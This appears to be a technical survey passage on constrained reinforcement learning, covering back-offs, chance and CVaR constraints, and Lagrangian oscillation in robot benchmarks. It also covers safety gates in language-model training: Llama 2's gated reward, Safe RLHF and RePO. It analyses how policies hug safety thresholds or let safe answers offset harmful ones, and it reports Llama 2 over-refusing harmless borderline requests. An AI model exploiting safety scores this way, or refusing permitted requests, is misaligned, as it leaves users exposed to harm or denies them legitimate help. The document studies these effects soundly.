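A second run with a lower β can also test whether helpfulness conflicts with safety. If it does, weakening the penalty lets the policy move closer to the cutoff, and reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the average passing score from 0.92 to 0.82. If there is no conflict, the average stays at 1.03 because the passing answers keep their old proportions at any β.

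Under the KL formula, failing answers keep the shape of the reference policy's distribution and average about 0.34 in the medicine example. The normally distributed policy with σ = 0.05 has a similar failure rate, but its failures are near misses that average 0.78. A language model probably falls between the two. It can learn to avoid whole types of answers that fail, as the formula assumes, but it cannot cut off its distribution at exactly 0.8, so some near misses are likely.

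### Room heating with a noisy sensor

*Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) reports a margin of the first kind in controllers for a bedroom in an experimental building in Switzerland. Every 15 minutes, a controller chose how much to heat or cool the room. At night the temperature had to stay between 23 and 24°C. During the day, the lower bound fell to 21°C in the heating season, and the upper bound rose to 26°C in the cooling season. The controllers trained in a simulation built from more than three years of data, with a little random noise added to each temperature reading.

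The reward was a penalty for energy use plus a penalty for every degree outside the bounds. It had no gate, so the penalty for a reading slightly outside the bounds was only slightly larger than for one inside. Using 1 kW of power carried the same penalty as being half a degree outside the bounds.

For comparison, Di Natale and colleagues calculated the best heating schedule given complete knowledge of the future, including the noise in every reading. This schedule used just enough energy to hold the temperature at the bound, except when later sunshine would overheat the room. The trained controllers usually heated or cooled slightly more than necessary when the bounds were tight. Di Natale and colleagues attribute this to the noise, because a temperature right at the bound would often produce a reading outside it.

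That fits the theory, and it also shows that a margin can form without a sudden drop in reward, as long as straying outside the limit lowers the reward more than staying the same distance inside. The researchers did not report the size of the margin or train controllers without noise for comparison, so the experiment does not establish how much of the extra heating was due to noise. The margin also did not eliminate violations. Over nearly 2,000 three-day simulations, the typical controller used about as much energy as the ideal schedule but had a little over 20 percent more comfort violations.

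The weight on energy use in the reward also mattered. At four times the original weight, a controller used very little energy and barely improved comfort over simple rule-based thermostats. At eight times, it stopped heating and cooling altogether, much as the policy in the medicine example stops trying to pass the cutoff once it is above 2.

### Back-offs: choosing the margin in advance

The margin that maximizes reward may still allow more failures than a developer can accept. Engineers who control chemical plants deal with this by tightening the limit during training by an amount called a *back-off*. If a quantity must stay below d, they train the controller to keep its average below d − b, where the back-off b is large enough to cover most of the random variation.

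The required size of b depends on a *chance constraint*, which requires the true limit to hold with at least a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. This is stricter than the average constraints discussed earlier, and it differs from limits on the mean or tail of an episode's cost. A *joint* chance constraint requires every limit to hold at every step of the same run with at least that probability.

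One way to handle a joint constraint is to divide the permitted risk among the steps. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of each step's failure probability. A total risk of 1 percent over ten steps therefore allows 0.1 percent per step. This division is cautious because a run that fails at one step often fails at the next, and the sum counts both failures. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes the main alternative, which is to simulate whole runs and treat each as a single random outcome.

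Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, calculated back-offs from simulations in four steps:

1. Train a policy with no back-off.
2. Simulate many runs. For each limit and time step, set the initial back-off to a high percentile of the cost minus its average. If the spread stayed the same, lowering the average by this amount would put that percentile exactly at the limit.
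3. Multiply the back-offs by an adjustable factor, retrain the policy, and count how many simulated runs respect every limit.
4. Adjust the factor and repeat until the success rate is as close as possible to the target, after allowing for sampling error.

Retraining is necessary because training under a tighter limit changes how the policy behaves and may change how much its costs vary. The search used Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings when each trial requires a lot of computation, and took at most 13 rounds.

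They tested this on a simulated reactor in which microbes produce phycocyanin, a natural blue pigment. The limits were on the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to microbes. In the first test, the equations were known but some parameters were uncertain. In the second, the policy trained on a statistical model fitted to only eight simulated batches.

| Test | Target for runs within all limits | Without back-offs | With back-offs | Final product, without and with |
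|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 and 0.163 |
| Fitted model | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 and 0.153 |

The policies trained without back-offs settled so close to the limits that ordinary variation often pushed them past. Adding back-offs fixed this but reduced the product by about 2 percent in the first test and 11 percent in the second. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) lists the method as an advance on earlier ones that met constraints only on average.

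A formula can replace the initial simulations. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, used the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. For a permitted failure probability p, it gives a back-off of:

b = σ · √((1 − p) / p)

b is very large because the formula has to cover every possible distribution. For p = 1 percent, b is about 10 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 if the costs are known to be normal. Mowbray and colleagues divided a total risk of 0.1 percent among three limits, for which the formula gives about 55 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 for normal costs. They therefore multiplied each back-off by a factor between 0 and 1, tuned by Bayesian optimization.

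The simulated process used algae to make lutein, a yellow pigment. All 500 test runs stayed within the limits, and the most extreme came very close to them. A plan optimized without accounting for randomness scored about 9 percent higher on the production objective but met all the limits in only 5 to 7 percent of runs.

A margin does not always reduce reward. Mowbray and colleagues also tested a standard controller that recalculated its plan at every step but ignored randomness. Random variation often pushed it into situations where it could find no plan within the limits. The controller stayed within the limits in 15 percent of runs and scored 11.58 on average, compared with 15.23 for the policy with back-offs.

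In the medicine example with σ = 0.05, suppose the developer wants no more than one answer in 1,000 to score below 0.8. If scores are normally distributed, the mean must be about 0.955, compared with 0.907 at the optimum, and the average reward falls from 0.537 to 0.522. The Cantelli–Chebyshev back-off would put the mean at 2.38, which is close to the score of a flat refusal.

With a per-output gate, the developer needs to add only part of the desired margin to the cutoff, because the policy's mean already settles above the cutoff. Training with a cutoff of 0.85 moves the best mean to about 0.956, and about 0.09 percent of answers then score below 0.8.

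This calculation holds only while the spread stays the same. If users ask a wider range of questions than in training and σ doubles to 0.1, with the mean unchanged, about 6 percent of answers score below 0.8. Mowbray and colleagues similarly warn that their controller is likely to perform worse when a batch starts from conditions that its training did not cover. A back-off based on the spread of gate scores also does not correct for errors in the scores themselves, so an unsafe answer with a gate score of 0.95 still passes.

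## How constrained reinforcement learning behaves around a cost limit

When the boundary theorem applies, the best permitted policy has a mean cost exactly at the limit. The Lagrange multiplier needed to find that policy is unknown at the start of training, and measurements of cost are noisy. Many algorithms therefore adjust the multiplier during training, which tends to make the mean cost swing above and below the limit.

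Researchers have mostly studied behavior around a cost limit with simulated robots. In the navigation tasks of Safety Gym, a benchmark from 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, a robot moves towards goals in an arena with randomly placed hazards. Each time step in a hazard typically adds 1 to the cost, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is a mean cost of 25 per episode.

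### One round of training

Lagrangian training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their costs to estimate the mean cost J_c.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + K · (J_c − d)), where d is the limit and K is a small number that sets the speed.
3. Change the policy slightly in the direction that raises J_r − λJ_c, the expected reward minus the weighted cost.

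Suppose the limit is 25, K is 0.01 and λ is 1. If the batch's mean cost is 35, λ rises to 1.1 and cost counts for more in the next policy update. If the mean cost is 15, λ falls to 0.9. The multiplier stops changing only when the mean cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the mean cost is below the limit, which are the two cases complementary slackness allows. Safe RLHF applies a similar loop to language models.

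### Why the cost swings around the limit

Step 2 makes the multiplier a running total of past violations, minus any past slack. Control engineers call this *integral control*. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses this comparison to explain why the cost oscillates. The running total keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit.

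A simple model shows the cycle. Suppose the right multiplier is 1, and each policy update raises the mean cost by 4 times the amount by which λ falls short of 1, or lowers it by 4 times the excess. With K at 0.01, a full cycle takes about 31 rounds:

| Round | Mean cost | Multiplier | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 1.0 | The cost is over the limit, so the multiplier rises. |
| 8 | 25 | 1.5 | The multiplier is too high, so the cost keeps falling. |
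| 16 | 15 | 1.0 | The cost is under the limit, so the multiplier falls. |
| 24 | 25 | 0.5 | The multiplier is too low, so the cost overshoots again. |

In the simple model, the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, and the oscillations never die out. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. Real problems usually have some damping, but Stooke and colleagues still saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments.

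In their experiments, increasing K made the swings smaller and shorter until they disappeared. But the robot also earned less reward, apparently because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the limiting case in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in λ, so the exact best response is to set λ to either zero or its maximum. Their method avoids these jumps and met the mean-cost budget in all six settings they tested.

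The right size of correction also depends on how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, point out that the same change in a network's parameters may alter the cost a lot in one region and very little in another. Their algorithm adds an extra correction whenever the policy is over the limit, and makes it weaker where the cost changes more sharply with the parameters.

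### Damping the swing with a PID controller

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running total with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which has long been standard in engineering. It adds up three terms and sets the multiplier to zero if the sum is negative:

λ = K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (running total) + K_D · (latest rise in cost)

The proportional term responds immediately. With K_P at 0.05, a mean cost of 35 adds 0.5 to the multiplier, and this addition falls to zero as the cost returns to 25. In the simple model, the swing then shrinks to about 2 percent of its original size within one cycle.

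Without the integral term's running total, the proportional term could hold the multiplier at 1 only if the cost stayed 20 above the limit permanently, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. The integral term removes this lasting violation.

The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still below the limit. In one of the harder tasks, this prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. Proportional control also damped the swings in that task at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, with little loss of reward. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats the classic and PID updates as special cases.

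None of these changes removes the multiplier's floor at zero. Fan and colleagues note that once the multiplier reaches zero, training has no further signal about how far the policy is below the limit. Only the pursuit of reward can then raise the cost again.

### Where the mean cost ends up

The clearest example of mean cost following its limit comes from a simulated robot hand. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) trained the hand to pick up a ball, with a cost of 0.01 whenever it strayed outside a narrow path. They used Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which chooses each small policy update so that the predicted mean cost stays within the limit. In separate runs with limits of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, the mean cost stayed at the limit for most of training, which is strong evidence that the limit determined the mean cost.

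Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. One of them, PPO-Lagrangian, adds the basic multiplier loop to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its average cost over the last 100 rounds of training was between 22.0 and 30.5 in every task, and above the limit in four of them. EPO, which uses a different kind of penalty, averaged only 11 to 19 in the five locomotion tasks but came close to 25 in navigation.

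The results in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) are more scattered. PPO-Lagrangian finished above the limit in six of 20 navigation tasks and within 10 percent of it in only two. In four tasks its cost rounded to 0.00, usually with very little reward. During training, it spent more time than CPO both far above the limit and far below it.

Adding a PID controller made training smoother and reduced the time spent far above the cost limit, but the final policy still exceeded the limit in 11 of the 20 navigation tasks.

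Ji and colleagues also found much larger swings in navigation than in locomotion, where the robot only has to run without exceeding a speed limit. They connect this to the randomness of the navigation tasks. An unlucky set of hazard layouts can raise the measured cost even if the policy has not changed. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 50, the average of 20 episodes will typically be off by about 11, and the multiplier responds to that error as it would to a real change in cost.

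Fan and colleagues tested their boundary-seeking algorithm on one navigation task, PointGoal1, in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals. They compared it with two algorithms without a learned multiplier, CRPO and ESPO. CRPO improves reward when the policy is within the cost limit and reduces cost when it exceeds the limit. ESPO combines the two aims according to the angle between their gradients. CRPO and ESPO settled well inside the limit, while the boundary-seeking algorithm stayed close to it and earned the most reward.

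The update pulls the cost towards the limit. It also removes from the reward gradient whatever would change the cost, so that this part of the update raises reward while holding the cost constant. Below the limit, the pull can make the effective weight on cost negative, which rewards the policy for incurring cost. If the best policy has a cost below the limit, this pushes training away from that policy.

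The experiment covers one task and includes no multiplier-based algorithm, and Fan and colleagues caution against using it to rank the methods in general.

### What happened when AutoCost set a stricter limit

An obvious response to oscillation is to tighten the limit, as with a back-off. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried this in Safety Gym in *AutoCost*, aiming for zero violations. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost of both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian fell to about 0.5. With a limit of zero, both still had violations after training converged.

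A cost limit of zero is especially hard to meet. Costs in these tasks cannot be negative, so the mean is zero only if every episode is free of violations, and any deviation from the limit is a violation.

He and colleagues then tried negative limits, which no policy can satisfy. CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but it lost a lot of reward. Since it could never get within the limit, every update went towards reducing cost and none towards the task. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. He and colleagues attribute this to the negative limit only applying a similar penalty at every update.

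Changing the cost function worked better than changing the cost limit. He et al. first added a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to a hazard, which penalized it while it could still turn away. PPO-Lagrangian then had almost no violations and still earned a satisfactory reward, but CPO earned much less than before. The researchers next searched automatically for an additional cost function, starting with 50 random candidates and repeatedly modifying the best ones. With the function they found, both algorithms reached zero violations at a reward comparable to the original.

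### Safe on average, unsafe in single episodes

A policy whose mean cost is exactly at the limit may still have very high-cost episodes. To measure how high these costs get, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, then ran each final policy for 100 episodes with a new layout each time. They reported both the mean cost and the average cost of the ten worst episodes.

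Three of the algorithms add a Lagrange multiplier to a standard method (SAC, TRPO or PPO). The other two, FOCOPS and CPO, constrain each policy update more directly. The last column follows from the two before it:

| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
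| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

The three algorithms with the highest return on PointGoal1 had mean costs of 47 to 52, about twice the limit. Across all three tasks, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

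CPO is the only entry with a mean cost below 25, but the mean is a poor summary of its episodes. Nine tenths of them had an average cost of about 6. The remaining tenth averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost.

These mean costs are also much higher than those in other studies of PointGoal tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 47 here but about 23 in Ji and colleagues' benchmark. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 55 here, about 38 in that benchmark, and 22 in the late-training averages of Belouadah and colleagues. Different settings may explain part of the gap.

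The measurement method may also matter. Training logs average over many rounds in which the policy picks its actions with some randomness, whereas Tetteh and Fleming tested only the final policy and had it always take its average action. The multiplier controls the cost of the random version, so removing the randomness may change the cost. Training may also end at a bad point in an oscillation. In one of their runs on a different task, the robot scored 2,715 partway through training, but the final policy scored −628.

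### Limiting the worst episodes

The average of the worst tenth is an example of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes, for a chosen α. If 90 episodes out of 100 cost nothing and ten cost 100 each, the mean is 10 but the CVaR at 10 percent is 100. A multiplier that depends only on the mean would be the same for this policy as for one that costs 10 in every episode.

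CVaR also has a form that training algorithms can use without first sorting the episodes:

CVaR = min over η of [ η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α ]

C is the cost of an episode, and the best η separates the worst episodes from the others. In the example, setting η to 50 gives 50 + (0.1 × 50)/0.1, which is 100.

Limiting CVaR is stricter than a chance constraint, which limits only how often episodes exceed the cost limit. If the limit is 25, a chance constraint counts an episode that costs 26 the same as one that costs 400. If the worst tenth of episodes must average at most 25, no more than a tenth can exceed 25, and they can't exceed it by much unless other episodes in that tenth are far enough below 25 to offset the excess.

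Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of controlling the worst episodes in navigation:

- **Predicting danger:** A model estimated whether the robot could still avoid violations. Where it judged a state unsafe, training put safety ahead of reward.
- **Showing the remaining budget:** The policy could see how much of the episode's budget was left, and received a penalty instead of reward once it had spent it all.
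- **A multiplier based on the worst episodes:** The multiplier depended on an estimate of the costliest recent episodes instead of the mean.
- **Predicting the whole range of costs:** A model estimated the distribution of future costs for each action, and training penalized the upper end.

All four approaches failed on PointGoal1. Under stronger constraints, return fell towards zero, while the worst tenth still had an average cost of more than about 130, which often rose. Two of the approaches were repeated on PointButton1, where return was near zero and the worst tenth had an average cost of 200 to 420. The robot was therefore still unsafe when it gave up on the task. A robot that barely moves can accumulate a large cost if it comes to rest in a hazard, which would fit these results.

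### Why locomotion was easier

The same study had much more success with four locomotion tasks, in which a robot pays 1 for each step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming used an algorithm called OQ-SAC, which penalizes the upper end of predicted costs and keeps the multiplier fixed. These are its results next to SAC-Lagrangian on four of the eight tasks:

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: return | Worst tenth | OQ-SAC: return | Worst tenth |
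|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | 3,255 | 597 | 2,868 | 0 |
| Ant (locomotion) | 2,909 | 6.1 | 2,656 | 0.9 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | −0.2 | 475 | 4.6 | 358 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | −2.6 | 245 | 1.2 | 397 |

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, OQ-SAC eliminated violations and kept most of the return. Its mean cost was zero, against a limit of 25. The best policy would still use the whole budget, according to the boundary theorem, but speeding for 25 of 1,000 steps would probably add very little return.

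OQ-SAC's special treatment of the upper end was not essential, since a version that penalized only the mean predicted cost was also safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged robot. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian also became safe when Tetteh and Fleming lowered its training limit to 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, much like the back-offs used in chemical plants. With these limits, it earned rewards of 1,693 on HalfCheetah and 1,000 on Hopper. However, they ran each setting only once, and none of the limits they tried made PPO-Lagrangian safe on HalfCheetah.

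Tetteh and Fleming argue that a policy can control its worst episodes if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A runner can do this by staying just under the speed limit. On PointButton1, only 7 percent of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe, although some of them earned a high return. If the safe route to a goal is often blocked, penalizing cost more heavily mainly discourages the robot from pursuing the goal.

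A test that varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 gives this some support. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, return fell to 6.8 and the worst tenth reached 397. But each setting had only one training run, and the run with two hazards did not fit the pattern, with a return near zero and a worst tenth of 116. Every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so another difference between the two kinds of task could also be responsible.

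### Cantelli constraints

Estimating the worst episodes is difficult when they are rare. If a developer wants no more than 2 percent of episodes to exceed a limit, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains only about 20 that determine the CVaR at that level. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which they can estimate from the whole batch. Their algorithm, Canary, requires:

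μ + σ · √((1 − ε) / ε) ≤ ℓ

Here ℓ is the cost limit and ε is the share of episodes allowed to exceed it. Engineers have used this inequality, known as Cantelli's, to set back-offs, but in this case it is part of the training constraint, so the policy can meet it by making costs less variable as well as by lowering their average. For ε = 2 percent, the square root is 7, so if the limit is 100 and the mean cost is 30, the standard deviation can be at most 10.

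Any policy that meets this constraint also meets the CVaR constraint at the same level, and any policy that meets the CVaR constraint keeps violations within ε. Each stricter condition rules out more policies. The advantage in estimation also depends on most episodes having some cost, because if nearly all have none, the mean and standard deviation also depend on a few rare episodes.

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with unconstrained PPO, a version of CPO that limits the share of violations directly, and a version that limits CVaR. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a rebuilt version of PointGoal1, and IcyLake is a small grid with costly icy tiles. Each cell gives the share of episodes over the limit, followed by the return:

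| Task | No constraint | Share of violations | CVaR | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 69.4%; 1,321 | 3.0%; 203 | 3.8%; 123 | 0.2%; 81 |
| PointGoal | 51.2%; 69.0 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 1.1%; 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 30.8%; 1.00 | 4.1%; 0.96 | 2.0%; 0.93 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

Canary was the only method to average below 2 percent in all three tasks. It kept about two thirds of the unconstrained return on IcyLake but only about 6 percent on EcoAnt and PointGoal. The version of CPO that limits violations directly also lost more than 80 percent of the return on those two tasks, without reaching the target, so most of the loss there was not specific to Canary.

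As with back-offs, the Cantelli inequality was stricter than necessary. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended slightly outside the Cantelli constraint, but most kept violations below 2 percent.

Assuming a normal distribution instead would have greatly underestimated the violation rate. On EcoAnt, the limit was typically about six standard deviations above the mean cost. Normally distributed costs would exceed that limit in roughly one in a billion episodes, but the actual rate was about one in 500.

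## Safety and correctness gates in language-model training

In Safety Gym, a program computes the exact cost by counting the steps a robot spends in a hazard. A program cannot count the harm in a written answer, so language-model developers rely on gate models to score it.

### The two branches of the Llama 2 reward

The Llama 2 reward is the safety score on prompts tagged as risky. On other prompts, it is the safety score if that score is below 0.15 and the helpfulness score otherwise. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Touvron and colleagues then applied the logit function, ln(s / (1 − s)), to the selected score, which stretches differences near 0 and 1, and rescaled the results.

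Some invented answers show what each branch rewards:

| Prompt | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used | After the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| Untagged | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.14 | −1.82 |
| Untagged | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Untagged | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Tagged | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.16 | −1.66 |
| Tagged | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 2.94 |

On an untagged prompt, raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 adds about 3.2 to the reward. Raising it further to 0.95 adds nothing for safety, and the reward falls by 0.54 if the extra caution lowers helpfulness by 0.10. The answer with the highest reward therefore scores just above 0.15 on safety whenever caution makes answers less helpful. Unlike in the medicine example, the reward for failing answers rises as they approach the cutoff, so training can still improve a model that never passes.

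Under this rule, a safe refusal can receive a lower reward than an answer that fails the safety gate. A flat refusal of an untagged prompt might score 0.99 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness. Its reward would come from the 0.05, so it would receive less than an answer that failed the gate with a safety score of 0.14.

Most untagged prompts should not produce threshold hugging. A good answer to a question about soup is already safe, so improving the answer does not require lowering its safety score to 0.15. The prediction applies mainly to risky prompts that the tagging missed.

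On tagged prompts, the reward has no cutoff and always rises with the safety score. Because of the logit, raising the score from 0.98 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.50 to 0.67. Only the KL penalty and the length of training (200 to 400 rounds) limit the score. Helpfulness does not affect the reward on these prompts, so the more likely fault is too much caution.

When Touvron and colleagues trained with more safety data, their models refused harmless requests more often. The refusal rate stayed at about 0.05 percent on ordinary prompts but was much higher on 210 borderline ones, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The experiment changed the data and not the reward, so it does not show that the tagged branch caused the overcaution.

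### Looking for a pile-up in Meta's score distributions

Touvron and colleagues published two sets of safety-score distributions. The first compares two intermediate versions of the model, one trained with adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning and one without. With those prompts, scores on Meta's safety test set rose, many from low to high, and fewer answers scored near zero. The second set covers six models trained with between 0 and 100 percent of the available safety data, and the tail of very unsafe answers gradually disappears as the share rises.

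Neither set shows a pile-up at 0.15, but both are poor tests for one. People wrote the safety prompts to provoke unsafe answers, so these prompts resemble the tagged ones, where the theory predicts high scores and no hugging. The gate also may not have shaped these models. It was part of the reward for PPO, which Meta added only after the fourth version of its chat model, and the six models in the second set were trained with the recipe for supervised fine-tuning.

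Threshold hugging in Llama 2 is therefore inferred from the reward formula. A direct test would compare safety scores on untagged prompts before and after PPO.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF constrains the average cost, which leads to a different prediction. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on human judgements of which of two answers is more harmful and whether each answer is harmful at all. The second kind of judgement fixes the position of zero, because training pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. An answer with a cost of zero is therefore on the border. The cost model assigns an answer with a cost of −3 about a 5 percent chance of being harmful.

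The policy then maximizes expected reward subject to:

E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

C is the cost of answer y to prompt x, and the constant d tightens the limit, like a back-off. The appendix lists d as 0 in the first round and 3 in the second and third, so the mean cost had to be at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 after that.

Each round started from the previous round's model and used newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after the third round. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original.

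In the third round, answers moved towards higher reward while most of them stayed harmless. Dai and colleagues explain that the model was already safe enough, so training preserved its harmlessness instead of increasing it further. A policy well within its cost limit should behave this way. Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost. The highest and lowest weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than Safe RLHF on both.

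Scatter plots in the paper show the reward and cost of each answer before training and after each round. The original model's answers fall almost evenly on both sides of zero cost, and later ones lie mostly on the safe side. The plots are good evidence that the whole distribution moved, but poor evidence about hugging, for three reasons:

- **A different cost model:** Dai and colleagues scored the plotted answers with a single cost model trained on data from all three rounds. A cost of −3 on that scale need not match the −3 that limited training.
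- **No random sampling:** Each model gave only its most likely answer to each prompt, whereas the constraint applied to randomly sampled answers.
- **No predicted pile-up:** A cloud of points can meet an average constraint with its mean at exactly −3 and hardly any points there.

### How safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Under an average constraint, every unit of cost carries the same penalty, λ. Lowering a refusal's cost from −14 to −15 improves the training objective as much as lowering a harmful answer's cost from 10 to 9. Training therefore lowers cost wherever that reduces helpfulness least, which may be on prompts the model already refuses.

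If refusals have a cost of −15 and harmful answers have a cost of 10, a model could give harmful answers 60 percent of the time, refuse the rest of the time, and still have a mean cost of zero. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". Setting d to 3 would reduce the permitted share of harmful answers only to 48 percent.

Chittepu and colleagues derive a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with this kind of constraint, and it also has no break at zero, the border between safe and unsafe. If λ/β is 0.5, a response with a cost of −1 gains a factor of 2.7 in probability over an equally rewarding one with a cost of 1. A response with a cost of −11 gains the same factor over an equally rewarding one with a cost of −9, even though both are safe.

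### Penalizing each violation

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), gives no credit for costs below zero. It maximizes:

E[R(x, y)] − λ · E[max(C(x, y), 0)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R is the helpfulness reward. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers, then trains the model on helpfulness alone for the safe ones and on a mixture of helpfulness and cost for the unsafe ones. The weight λ grows with every violation, up to a maximum, and never falls. Peng and colleagues stress that it is not a Lagrange multiplier, because strong duality probably fails here. The average violation can never be negative, so no policy can satisfy the constraint with any slack.

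This removes compensation but brings back the incentive to hug the threshold. An answer with a cost of −10 gets no more credit for safety than one with a cost of −0.1, so if caution reduces helpfulness, the best answer has a cost of exactly zero.

Suppose the cost of a failing answer in the medicine example is 0.8 − g and there is no KL penalty. If the spread of the policy's scores is fixed, a small increase in the mean score lowers helpfulness by 0.5 per unit and lowers the penalty on each failing answer by λ per unit. These effects balance when the share of failing answers is 0.5/λ, whatever the shape of the noise. The failure rate is therefore 10 percent at λ = 5 and 1 percent at λ = 50. For normal noise with σ = 0.05, the margin at λ = 50 is 0.116. Since λ rises as long as violations continue, the margin should widen during training.

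### Where the mean costs ended up

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small language models. They measured costs with the cost model from Safe RLHF's first round and counted an answer as safe if its cost was zero or less:

| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Safe answers | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | n/a |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
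| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | n/a |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

These results do not fit a simple account of threshold hugging. Safe RLHF should have brought the mean cost to its limit, but both models ended far below 0 and even below −3. A mismatch between training and testing might explain this for Alpaca-7B, since Peng and colleagues tested a model that Dai's team had released. That explanation is weaker for Llama 3.2 3B, which Peng and colleagues trained themselves.

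More likely, Safe RLHF had not reached the optimum. RePO ended with both lower cost and higher helpfulness on each model, so a better policy existed. The boundary theorem applies only to the best feasible policy, so it does not predict where a worse one will stop. The multiplier may also have been too high when training ended, as often happens with simulated robots.

RePO's means are also far from zero, although its objective does not reward that distance. On these prompts, helpfulness and safety rose together, so the conflict that causes hugging may have been weak. There may also have been few responses near the cutoff. Dai and colleagues found that their cost model split responses into a safe cluster and an unsafe one, and a model that switches from complying to refusing moves directly from the unsafe cluster to the safe one.

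Even with a mean of −13.85, a group of answers could still fall just below zero. Ruling that out would require a histogram for each kind of prompt, especially those where a fuller answer is both more useful and more dangerous.

The Safe RLHF rows show how little a mean reveals about individual answers. The Llama model's mean cost was almost 7 below the limit of zero, yet the same cost model rated nearly a quarter of its answers unsafe. GPT-4, a stricter judge used on mostly different prompts, rated only 46 percent of the Llama model's answers safe.

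### Fixed penalties and high-confidence tests

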